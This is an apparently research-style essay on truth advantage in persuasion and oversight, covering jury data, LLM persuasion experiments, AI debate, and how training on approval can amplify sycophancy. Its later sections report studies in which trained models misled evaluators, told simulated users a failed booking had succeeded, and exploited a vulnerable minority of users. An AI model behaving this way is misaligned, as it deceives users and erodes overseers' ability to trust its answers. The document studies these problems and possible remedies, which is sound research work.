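An agreement rate of 78% implies an accuracy of about 87%. Spencer (2007), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, used newer American data and also estimated that juries were right at most 87% of the time. Under stronger assumptions, Spencer estimated that juries convicted 86% of guilty defendants and 25% of innocent ones, which would be a truth advantage of 61 points for the claim that the defendant is guilty.

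The weak point is the assumption that judge and jury err independently. They hear the same witnesses and lawyers, so a lie that fools one may well fool the other. Suppose they agree in 78% of cases but are both wrong in 10%. They are then both right in 68%, and exactly one is right in the remaining 22%, so their average accuracy is 68% plus half of 22%, or 79%. Without any assumption about shared mistakes, 78% agreement is compatible with average accuracy anywhere from 11% to 89%.

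Even a correct estimate would not show how much the arguments helped. Prosecutors drop weak cases, most defendants plead guilty or settle, and the lawyers at trial may not be equally good. Some disagreements may also come from different ideas about reasonable doubt rather than different views of the facts.

### Legal arguments before language models

Researchers can use language models to repeat a case with different advocates. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, had four models write arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The real judges had disagreed in every case. Twenty model set-ups then acted as judges, each choosing between arguments by two different advocates.

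Since the researchers assigned sides at random, the better advocate would have won half the time if skill made no difference. It typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest from 63% to over 90% of the time.

These cases have no agreed right answer, so the experiment can't measure a truth advantage, but it does suggest how easily unequal skill could hide one. Suppose a true answer would win 76% of the time between equal advocates, a lead of 200 Elo points. If the conversion from Elo points carries over, giving the false side an advocate who wins 63% of evenly balanced cases would cut the true answer's win rate to 65%. An advocate who wins 90% of them would cut it to 26%.

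Being hard to persuade was not always a sign of good judgment. Some small models seemed fairly hard to persuade when they heard both sides, but changed their verdicts in at least 75% of trials when they heard only the side they had rejected. The researchers suspect that these models couldn't tell the stronger of two arguments from the weaker, so the better advocate had little advantage. Swapping the order of the parties also changed the verdict in 11% to 58% of trials.

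Larger models held to their own views more firmly, except when an opposing argument looked like a user's challenge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 departed from its original verdict 11% of the time when it read only the opposing argument, but 55% of the time when the prompt also included that verdict, which made the argument look like such a challenge. Suttle and Lillis attribute the increase to sycophancy. They think that having two opposed parties argue largely removes the sycophancy because there is no single user to agree with.

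Both legal content and presentation may have influenced the judges. An advocate given a summary of the arguments from the real case beat a copy of itself without the summary in all eight comparisons, though usually by a small margin. But the model judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, while neither of two law graduates ranked it last. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs of arguments, so human experts don't provide a firm standard either.

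### What AI debate has borrowed from courts

| Courtroom safeguard | Use in AI debate |
|---|---|
| Opposed advocates | Standard |
| Exhibits the jury can inspect | Verified quotes, when there is a source text |
| Cross-examination | Barnes and Christiano added it, but many later experiments allow only rebuttals or questions from the judge |
| Screening of jurors | Khan and colleagues trained and tested their judges |
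| Several jurors | Some experiments combine judges' votes |
| Penalty for lying | Usually none apart from losing the debate |
| Duty to hand over evidence | Usually none |
| Burden of proof | Usually none, because the judge compares two answers |
| Exclusion of misleading material | Little beyond word limits and quote checks |

Unlike courts, debates between copies of one model give each side an equally skilled advocate. But a company that uses AI to argue a real dispute could buy a better model or more computing time than its opponent.

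The missing penalty for invented quotes should be one of the easier safeguards to add. A program that checks quotes could deduct points whenever a debater invents one, even if that debater wins. The results with maths problems suggest that a small penalty can work if it is certain to be applied, but this one would not stop debaters from selecting genuine quotes misleadingly.

A duty to hand over evidence makes little difference when both debaters have read the same short story. It would matter more if one model had run an experiment or searched a company's files and its opponent had not. A burden of proof would then help too, since the judge could rule against a debater who should have had the evidence but didn't produce it.

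## What happens as arguers become more persuasive

If a consultant always persuades the judge, the judge accepts false claims as often as true ones, so the truth advantage is zero, however large it was at first.

### The ceiling for a single arguer

Smaller gains in skill can help or hurt. Suppose that being true always multiplies a claim's odds of acceptance by four, and that a more skilled arguer raises the odds for true and false claims in the same proportion:

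| Odds of accepting a false claim | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | Truth advantage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 6% | 20% | 14 points | 57% |
| 1 to 2 | 33% | 67% | 33 points | 67% |
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 80% | 30 points | 65% |
| 4 to 1 | 80% | 94% | 14 points | 57% |
| 16 to 1 | 94% | 98% | 4 points | 52% |

The advantage of true claims is small at first because judges reject nearly everything a very poor arguer says. It grows as arguers improve, peaks when judges accept about half of all claims, and then shrinks. Measured in odds, the advantage is as large in the last row as in the first, but by then judges already accept nearly all true claims, so few are left to gain.

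Some judges are already close to this ceiling. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, judges learned the correct answer after each conversation. When GPT-4.5 had been right four times in a row, it persuaded 95% of unsure judges in the last conversation, and 96% of those to whom it defended a false answer. Only 40 judges had seen such a streak, but GPT-4.5's record of honesty clearly didn't protect them from being persuaded of a false answer afterward.

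The argument assumes that judges don't become more sceptical as arguers improve, but judges who receive feedback sometimes do. In the third experiment, GPT-4.5 argued against correct answers that judges were confident about. Among judges who had received feedback, it persuaded 67% if it had been right in their earlier conversations and 21% if it had been wrong.

In the paid quiz run by Liu, Salvi and colleagues, Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders but had a smaller truth advantage (43 points, compared with 50). If truth had multiplied the odds of persuading someone by the same factor for Claude as for the humans, Claude's advantage would have been about 45 points at its overall persuasion rate. The ceiling on persuasion rates therefore accounts for most of the difference.

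It accounts for less of the difference in the last experiment by Jones and colleagues, where the advantage was 32 points for human advisers and 15 for GPT-5, rather than the 26 that the same calculation predicts. The remaining 11-point gap could be chance, or it could arise because people have trouble defending answers they think are wrong. Jones and colleagues suggest that the advantage may diminish as AI systems become more persuasive, but two kinds of arguer are too few to establish a trend.

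### Why debate has no ceiling

Since exactly one side wins each debate, what matters there is which side gains more from skill.

Suppose a debater has an Elo rating of 100 with correct answers and 0 with incorrect ones. In debates between two copies, truth wins 64% of the time. Training could then change the ratings in several ways:

| Added to the correct rating | Added to the incorrect rating | Truth wins | Truth advantage |
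|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | 64% | 28 points |
| 300 | 200 | 76% | 52 points |
| 200 | 300 | 50% | 0 points |
| 200 | 400 | 36% | −28 points |

The structure of debate doesn't determine which row will apply. Khan and colleagues found that the correct side gained more from greater skill in debates where the story was hidden from the judge and quotes were verified, but that greater skill made the judge less accurate in consultancy. The ceiling can erase the truth advantage, but it doesn't create the risk in the last row, where arguing for the truth becomes a disadvantage.

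### What makes language models more persuasive

The largest experiments on AI persuasion measure how far people move on a 100-point scale towards a policy stance, such as support for a change to veterans' healthcare. Because these stances are opinions, the experiments can't measure any advantage true claims have over false ones, but they show how quickly persuasive skill is growing and where it comes from.

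Making language models bigger has made their single messages modestly more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*, had 24 models write 720 messages and tested them on 25,982 Americans. A model of average size moved readers by 5.8 points. Persuasion rose with the logarithm of a model's size, so each doubling added about 0.9 points.

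Most of that gain came from basic competence. The researchers scored messages on whether they were readable, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. After adjusting for this score, larger models were no longer clearly more persuasive, and the leading models of 2024 already had perfect scores. However, nobody had trained these models to persuade, and they couldn't reply to a reader's objections.

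Conversation gives a model more to work with. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 models. Conversations with two of the models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. The researchers then compared several ways of making the models more persuasive:

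| Change | Added persuasion | Persuasion without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in initial training (predicted) | 1.6 points | 10.6 points |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 points | 8.6 points |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | 2.3 points | 7.3 points |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, companies' own models | 0.6 points | 9.8 points |
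| Instructions to provide facts and evidence | 2.3 points | 8.3 points |
| Personalising the argument | 0.4 points | 8.5 points |

The two versions of GPT-4o differed in *post-training*, the later stage in which developers shape how a model behaves. That difference changed persuasiveness by more than the 3.2 points predicted from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

The researchers trained the reward model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion. At each turn, they used it to choose the reply with the highest predicted effect from at least 12 candidates. This made a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, about as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o, so an organisation that can't afford a leading model could still build a strong persuader.

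### The cost in accuracy

The most effective changes mostly made the models provide more information. Across eight sets of instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation went with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But many of those claims were wrong. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to provide information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. It was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the older version. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2 points. By contrast, training the same models to imitate persuasive conversations made them more accurate but not clearly more persuasive.

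Model size was an exception to this trade-off. Among open models the researchers had trained in the same way, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive settings. Such a system would move people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. It would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 30% of them would be inaccurate instead of 16%. Multiplying these averages gives about seven inaccurate claims per conversation, up from fewer than one, and about sixteen accurate claims, up from about five.

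The inaccurate claims may be a by-product of trying to say so much. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

### AI against expert persuaders

By 2026, language models were more persuasive than skilled people in text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared the two in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy stances, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

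| Human persuaders | Effect on opinions | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent another eight hours with the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They then wrote longer messages with more facts, but their gain in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance. The AI's 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters is based only on AI conversations from the same experiment. Measured the same way, its lead over the uncoached debaters had been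 6.0 points.

The researchers then made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to zero (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6 points), and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

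This suggests that most of the AI's lead came from quantity. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. But quantity doesn't explain everything, because the debaters seem to have been more persuasive per claim. The reported gains from coaching imply that they made only four or five claims per conversation, yet they tied with an AI that made about 12. The slowed AI also kept people talking for more turns, so it still wrote more in total.

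### What an advantage in quantity means for truth

People in these experiments were bad at noticing which claims were wrong. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

Claims are harder to check when there are more of them. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, so someone who heard 37 claims had at most about 23 seconds to check each one, compared with about three minutes each for a coached debater's four or five.

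An arguer who can say more doesn't necessarily help falsehood, however. True claims usually have more true facts in their favor, and a slow arguer may not have time to use them. Suppose 30 facts support a true claim, 10 support a false one, and each fact moves a judge by 0.3 points:

| Arguer | Movement on the true claim | Movement on the false claim | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes 5 claims, all accurate | 1.5 points | 1.5 points | 0 points |
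| Makes up to 30 claims, all accurate | 9 points | 3 points | 6 points |
| Makes 30 claims and can invent them | 9 points | 9 points | 0 points |

The slow arguer never runs out of facts on either side, so the true claim has no advantage. The fast arguer runs out of facts that support the false claim, which gives the true claim an advantage until the arguer starts making facts up. This example is simplified, since later claims in a conversation probably add less than earlier ones. But it would explain why a truth advantage appeared when Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only true claims. The example also suggests that checking what arguers say becomes more valuable as they get faster.

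Stafford describes a pessimistic possibility in which rival groups compete to find facts that support their side, then invent or distort facts when they run out of real ones. Stafford doubts that facts would lose all their value, because corruption can be partial.

No opponent took part in the conversations with experts. If both sides of a dispute used the same AI, neither would have an advantage in quantity, and the judge could hear a reply when one side invented a fact. If only one side had the AI, it could beat a rival who had a stronger case. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone had equal access to the models, companies could influence disputes by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

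### What "superhuman persuasion" would mean

Journalists who cover AI often call such results "superhuman persuasion". Clark (2026) covered the experiments with experts under the heading "Superpersuasion" in *Import AI 462*, a newsletter on AI research. If "superhuman" means doing better than the best available people at the same task, the models meet that standard in text conversations with strangers. None of the 275 people who acted as persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

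A stronger meaning is the ability to convince almost anyone of almost anything, and the models were far from that. Among people who initially opposed the assigned policy, only 48% supported it after talking with the AI, though that was more than the 24% to 34% who did after talking with a person.

Some people use the term even more broadly. One contributor to the online discussion *my brush with superhuman persuasion* argues that bribing or blackmailing someone is the most effective method. Bribery or blackmail could make a person act as though a claim were true, but it wouldn't make the claim more convincing, so it is irrelevant to the truth advantage.

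The ceiling depends on how many claims a judge accepts, whether or not the arguer is better than a human. An AI can outperform world champions on political questions and still get less than halfway to the ceiling. GPT-4.5, a much older model, nearly reached the ceiling with people who were unsure about a reasoning puzzle and had learned to trust the model.

### Persuasion outside experiments

Experiments probably overstate how much influence a persuasive AI would have in ordinary life. Researchers pay participants to sit through a long conversation, but a political campaign has to get voters' attention first. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting their attention is harder than persuading them. Simon cites an estimate that persuading one voter, including the cost of reaching people, costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 by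 traditional methods. The saving is only a quarter to a half, even though generating the text costs almost nothing.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute also leaves open whether people would choose to have the long, fact-filled conversations that were most persuasive in the institute's research. Hackenburg and colleagues add that psychology may limit how far anyone can be persuaded, however skilled the arguer.

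The effects also fade. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4. The remaining 0.4 points could be due to chance. In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers by 7 pence, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

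These are mostly reasons to expect weaker effects outside experiments, and few come from measuring persuasion there. Repeated conversations might strengthen the effects or make them last, and hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week without a campaign having to reach them. Limited attention holds back true claims as well as false ones, so it can reduce the harm from a persuasive liar without giving truth any advantage. It offers little protection when someone's job is to read and rate a model's answers, because that person is already paying attention.

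## What a partial truth advantage does to training on approval

Training a model on approval can make it less truthful even when judges prefer true answers on average, because training can change the model's answers to some questions and not others.

Suppose a model can give either a true or a false answer to each of 100 questions. On 80 of them, judges approve the true answer 20 percentage points more often than the false one. On the other 20, they approve the false answer 10 points more often. The mean truth advantage is 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 10 = 14 points, so a model that had to answer every question truthfully or every question falsely would get more approval by answering truthfully. But a model that can tell the two groups apart gets the most approval by answering the 80 truthfully and the 20 falsely. This raises its average approval by 2 points compared with answering every question truthfully,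 and makes 20% of its answers false.

### How accuracy can rise and then fall

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this kind of effect for *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. In their idealised version of RLHF, training makes some of the model's existing answers more common and others rarer. If all true answers to a question earn one reward and all false answers another, then

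odds of a true answer after training = odds before × e^(β*g*)

where *g* is the reward for a true answer minus the reward for a false one, and β (beta) is the strength of the training pressure. Suppose the model starts out right 90% of the time on each of the 100 questions, and its reward is the share of judges who approve. Then *g* is 0.2 on the 80 questions and −0.1 on the 20:

| Training pressure (β) | Right on the 80 | Right on the 20 | Right overall |
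|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 96% | 85% | 94% |
| 10 | 99% | 77% | 94% |
| 20 | 100% | 55% | 91% |
| 50 | 100% | 6% | 81% |

Mild pressure makes the model more accurate, because most of its early mistakes are on questions where judges favor the truth. Once it has corrected those, more pressure mainly leads it to answer more of the other 20 questions falsely. Average approval rises with each row of the table, so a developer who tracked only approval would not notice when accuracy began to fall.

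Shapira and colleagues also measured how often reward models score wrong answers above right ones. They took factual questions on which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score. When the researchers had a model write several replies and kept the one the reward model scored highest, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest. The percentage would probably be lower for ordinary questions, since every user in this test was pushing for a wrong answer.

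The difference can also be between users rather than questions. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one experiment, only 2% of the users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background details and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else suitable advice. In another, it learned to say that a failed booking had succeeded, because users couldn't see the error. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often rated the trained models no worse than before. The experiments show that a model can learn to exploit a small minority of users, but not how often real ratings would have this effect, because the users were simulated.

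### Keeping the best of many drafts

Judges may also favor the truth in typical answers but not in the highest-scoring ones. Suppose a model writes equal numbers of true and false drafts, and judges' scores for each kind follow a bell curve. True drafts average 6 with a standard deviation of 1, and false drafts average 5 with a standard deviation of 2. A randomly chosen true draft outscores a randomly chosen false one 67% of the time. But 6.7% of the false drafts score above 8, compared with 2.3% of the true ones, so about 75% of the drafts above 8 are false.

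In best-of-N selection, this makes the result depend on the number of drafts:

| Drafts to choose from | Chance that the highest-scoring one is false |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 41% |
| 16 | 60% |
| 100 | 89% |

Choosing between two drafts favors the truth but choosing among 16 favors falsehood, so a developer who tested the procedure with two drafts would get the wrong idea of what it does at scale. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that best-of-N makes a trait more common if drafts with that trait are overrepresented near the top of the ranking. They also show that, under strong optimization pressure, a few very highly rewarded answers can push RLHF in the opposite direction from the average reward.

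False drafts may not always vary more than true ones. Khan and colleagues ran debates about stories the judges couldn't read. When they kept the best of 16 drafts, judges became more accurate, probably because an opponent could expose many of the most convincing false drafts.

### When the model can't find the true answer

Both examples assume that the model sometimes produces the true answer. If it never does, the truth advantage has no effect on training, however large it is, because the judge only compares false drafts with each other. Training then favors whatever makes one false draft more convincing than another. With the scores above, the best of 16 false drafts would average about 8.5, compared with 6 for a typical true draft.

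Suppose judges accept 70% of true answers and 55% of false ones, and the model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right. The honest reply is "I don't know", but guessing would win approval 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 55% = 56.5% of the time. Training will favor "I don't know" only if judges approve of it more often than that, and judges who want an answer may not.

### Testing RLHF on human evaluators

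Wen and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on whether RLHF makes models more misleading. They trained small models in three settings, then asked people to judge 250 answers from before training and 250 from after. In two settings, the model answered a question about a story and argued for its answer. The 35 evaluators could see the story, which was about 5,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), but had only three minutes. In the third, the model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to test it. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments.

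| Setting | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

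Correctness barely changed in any of them. If about half the story answers were right, the error rates imply that the truth advantage fell from about 18 points to 4 with the general reward model. With the other reward model it fell from about 14 points to −17, so evaluators had become more likely to approve a false answer than a true one. They put in no less effort after the training than before, still using the full three minutes on stories and spending slightly longer on programs.

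Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later challenged these findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found from the code that the training had cut each story to under 500 tokens, roughly a tenth of its average length. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to settle the question, so the model being trained usually couldn't find the true answer. The reward model never saw the story, so it couldn't have recognised the true answer either. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model ended up choosing the same option, A or B, about 98% of the time.

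They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, using a newer language model and giving both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. The reward hacking also disappeared when they used the newer model with the shortened stories, although accuracy then stayed near chance. So the missing text explains why the model didn't learn to answer correctly, but the reward hacking may also have depended on which model they trained.

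This seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models mislead people, though people still approved more wrong answers after the training. Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluation. In the programming setting, the training had cut off only about a third of the problems. Wen and colleagues defended leaving out the story as realistic, because human raters often can't check a long source either. Raters do often lack time, but a developer would normally let the model read the text it has to answer questions about.

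Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correct answers. These models became more accurate and, when wrong, misled evaluators far less often. This suggests the misleading arguments came from rewarding approval, not from reinforcement learning in general.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern. RLHF increased the number of responses with a perfect rating by 48%, but when the model advised shoppers, RLHF also increased all four kinds of misleading language the study measured: paltering, unverified claims, vague wording and empty rhetoric. On questions about politics, the increases were between 4% and 10%. Costello and colleagues' participants rated arguments for conspiracy theories higher than arguments against them, so training on those ratings would have rewarded a model for arguing the false side.

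### Debate as a training signal

An opponent might prevent some of this by pointing out the flaws in convincing false answers. Kenton and colleagues tested this idea in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which works like RLHF but uses a model as the judge. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard competition mathematics. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions and did not change during training. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

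1. The model writes a solution.
2. In the debate version, a copy of the model writes a short critique.
3. The judge decides eight times whether the final answer is correct.
4. The solver's reward is the share of those decisions in its favor, and the critic's reward is the rest.
5. Training updates the one model that plays both roles.

Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell, as in the example with 100 questions. The judge also got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and its written checks shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak.

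| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| The right answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's approval and training on the right answers. The 2-point gain is small, and the statistics overstate how certain it is because they treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. It matters more that accuracy did not collapse, because a developer without right answers to compare against wouldn't know when to stop training. The critic version learned more slowly, which could have delayed a collapse, but its accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there.

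Kenton and colleagues also told some solvers to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and these solvers' accuracy recovered to about the usual peak, with or without a critic. Giving correct solutions was evidently the easier way to win at first, so the truth did have an advantage with this judge, but on some problems the advantage was too small to withstand long training.

The critics did less well. Late in training they pointed out real gaps in solutions, but also quibbled over wording and almost never admitted that a solution was right, even when instructed to. Kenton and colleagues partly accept this because they plan to discard the critic after training and keep only the solver, so a dishonest critic does no harm as long as it pushes the solver towards correct answers. But accuracy collapsed when critiques had no length limit. The researchers had to cap them at 150 words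 or fewer, which could also cut off a valid objection that takes longer to explain.

In a separate test, critics were rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict. They learned to identify correct solutions fairly well when rewarded for that alone, but learned only slowly to convince the judge.

The experiments also suggest that a weakness in the judge can affect more than a few questions. Models trained on the judge's approval scored almost as well on new problems as on those they had practised, while the gap was much larger for models trained on the right answers. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a judge makes the same exploitable errors on many problems, while mathematical skill is more specific to each problem. If so, a tactic a model learns on the 20 questions where the false answer is more persuasive could spread to the other 80.

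Wells and colleagues (2026) got a more mixed result. According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells's group also trained solvers and critics on mathematics with a weaker model as judge, but used easier problems, most of which their model, Qwen3-30B, could already solve. They made the problems harder by limiting the length of the model's reasoning. Solvers became more accurate, but critics increasingly won with baseless objections.

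Solvers can improve under such a judge because their incentive depends only on the truth advantage. If bad critiques raise the judge's rejection rate equally for correct and wrong solutions, being correct still increases a solver's chance of approval by as much as before.

Elasky and colleagues measured reward quality without training anything on the reward. In their programming tests, adding a second consultant instead of a critic didn't produce the same benefit as debate, so debate's benefit came from the independent check, not the extra computation.

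They consider rewarding a wrong answer worse than rejecting a right one, because it teaches bad reasoning, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. When a model produces right and wrong answers equally often, the two errors weaken the incentive for truth by the same amount. But when it produces only wrong answers, there are no right ones to reject, and what it learns depends entirely on which wrong ones the judge accepts. Their argument is therefore strongest on the hardest questions, where developers most need help from a judge.

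All three studies used model judges on mathematics, programming or puzzles, so the results may not carry over to people. Carro and colleagues found that debate improved human judgments about unfamiliar science but gave mixed results with model judges, so people might judge better than these experiments suggest. But people might also be more easily swayed by a critic's tone than models are, and none of these studies trained a critic against human judges. The results apply more directly if developers use models as judges, which Kenton and colleagues expect because people can't review millions of words of AI work quickly enough.

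### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Effect on the truth advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable evidence | Increases it where a fact can settle the question | Real evidence can be selective |
| An opponent | Increases it where the opponent knows more than the judge | The opponent can win with bad objections |
| Feedback from ground truth | Raises it to 100 points on the answers it covers | Many tasks have no known right answer |
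| Withholding reward when judges are unsure | Removes a negative advantage on those questions | Judges can be confidently wrong |

Increasing truth's average advantage isn't enough if false answers still do at least as well on some questions. In Elasky and colleagues' successful pairings, debate made judges 7 to 10 points less likely to accept wrong solutions. Suppose an opponent has that effect on all 100 questions. Truth's lead grows to between 27 and 30 points on the 80 questions where it was already ahead, but on the other 20 it goes from −10 to between −3 and 0, so true answers still get no more approval than false ones there. An opponent who helped only on those 20 questions, by 15 points, would raise the average by just 3 points, but true answers would then get more approval on every question.

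Checkable evidence can matter a lot on a single question, because one verified passage may rule out the false answer. Accuracy was near chance when Chandna and colleagues shortened the story, and rose to 72% when they gave both models the full text. Since they changed what both models could read, the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from a better-informed judge. Evidence helps less when no single fact settles a question, or when a misleading selection of true facts supports the wrong answer.

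Ground truth is the most powerful remedy where it exists, and it doesn't have to cover every answer. Suppose a developer grades a random share *s* of the answers against the truth, giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and leaves the rest to judges. On the 20 questions where truth trails by 10 points,

truth advantage = 100*s* − 10(1 − *s*)

This is positive once *s* exceeds 1/11, so checking one answer in ten would be enough. The model must not be able to predict which answers the developer will check, and the checks must include the kinds of question that judges get wrong. The remedy fails if nobody can check those questions. A checker can also reward flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

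Withholding reward removes the incentive for falsehood without creating one for truth. If judges recognised that they were unsure about all 20 questions and the developer left those questions out of training, the model would stay about 90% right on them instead of dropping to 6%. The developer has to leave out the whole question, because giving zero points to each answer that leaves a judge unsure would reward the model for making judges feel certain.

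This remedy depends on judges being less confident when they are wrong. Confident verdicts were more reliable in the debates run by Khan and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues, but not in the debates about detective stories. Training can also weaken the link between confidence and accuracy. Wen and colleagues' evaluators were completely confident in more of the wrong answers about stories after the model was trained with RLHF.

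Shapira and colleagues propose a more targeted correction for sycophancy. They subtract just enough reward from answers that agree with a user's mistake to stop those answers from becoming more common. In the example, a penalty of 0.1 on false answers to the 20 questions would keep the model at 90%. They prove that this changes the result of RLHF as little as possible, but they haven't tested it in training. The correction requires a way to detect agreement with a false belief, and a model trained hard enough could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes too.

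Some simpler changes have failed. When Kenton and colleagues had the judge choose between two solutions instead of assessing one, the model learned to exploit the judge faster. Requiring short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and made the decline steeper. In preliminary tests, debates with a critic that didn't learn alongside the solver did no better than the judge alone.
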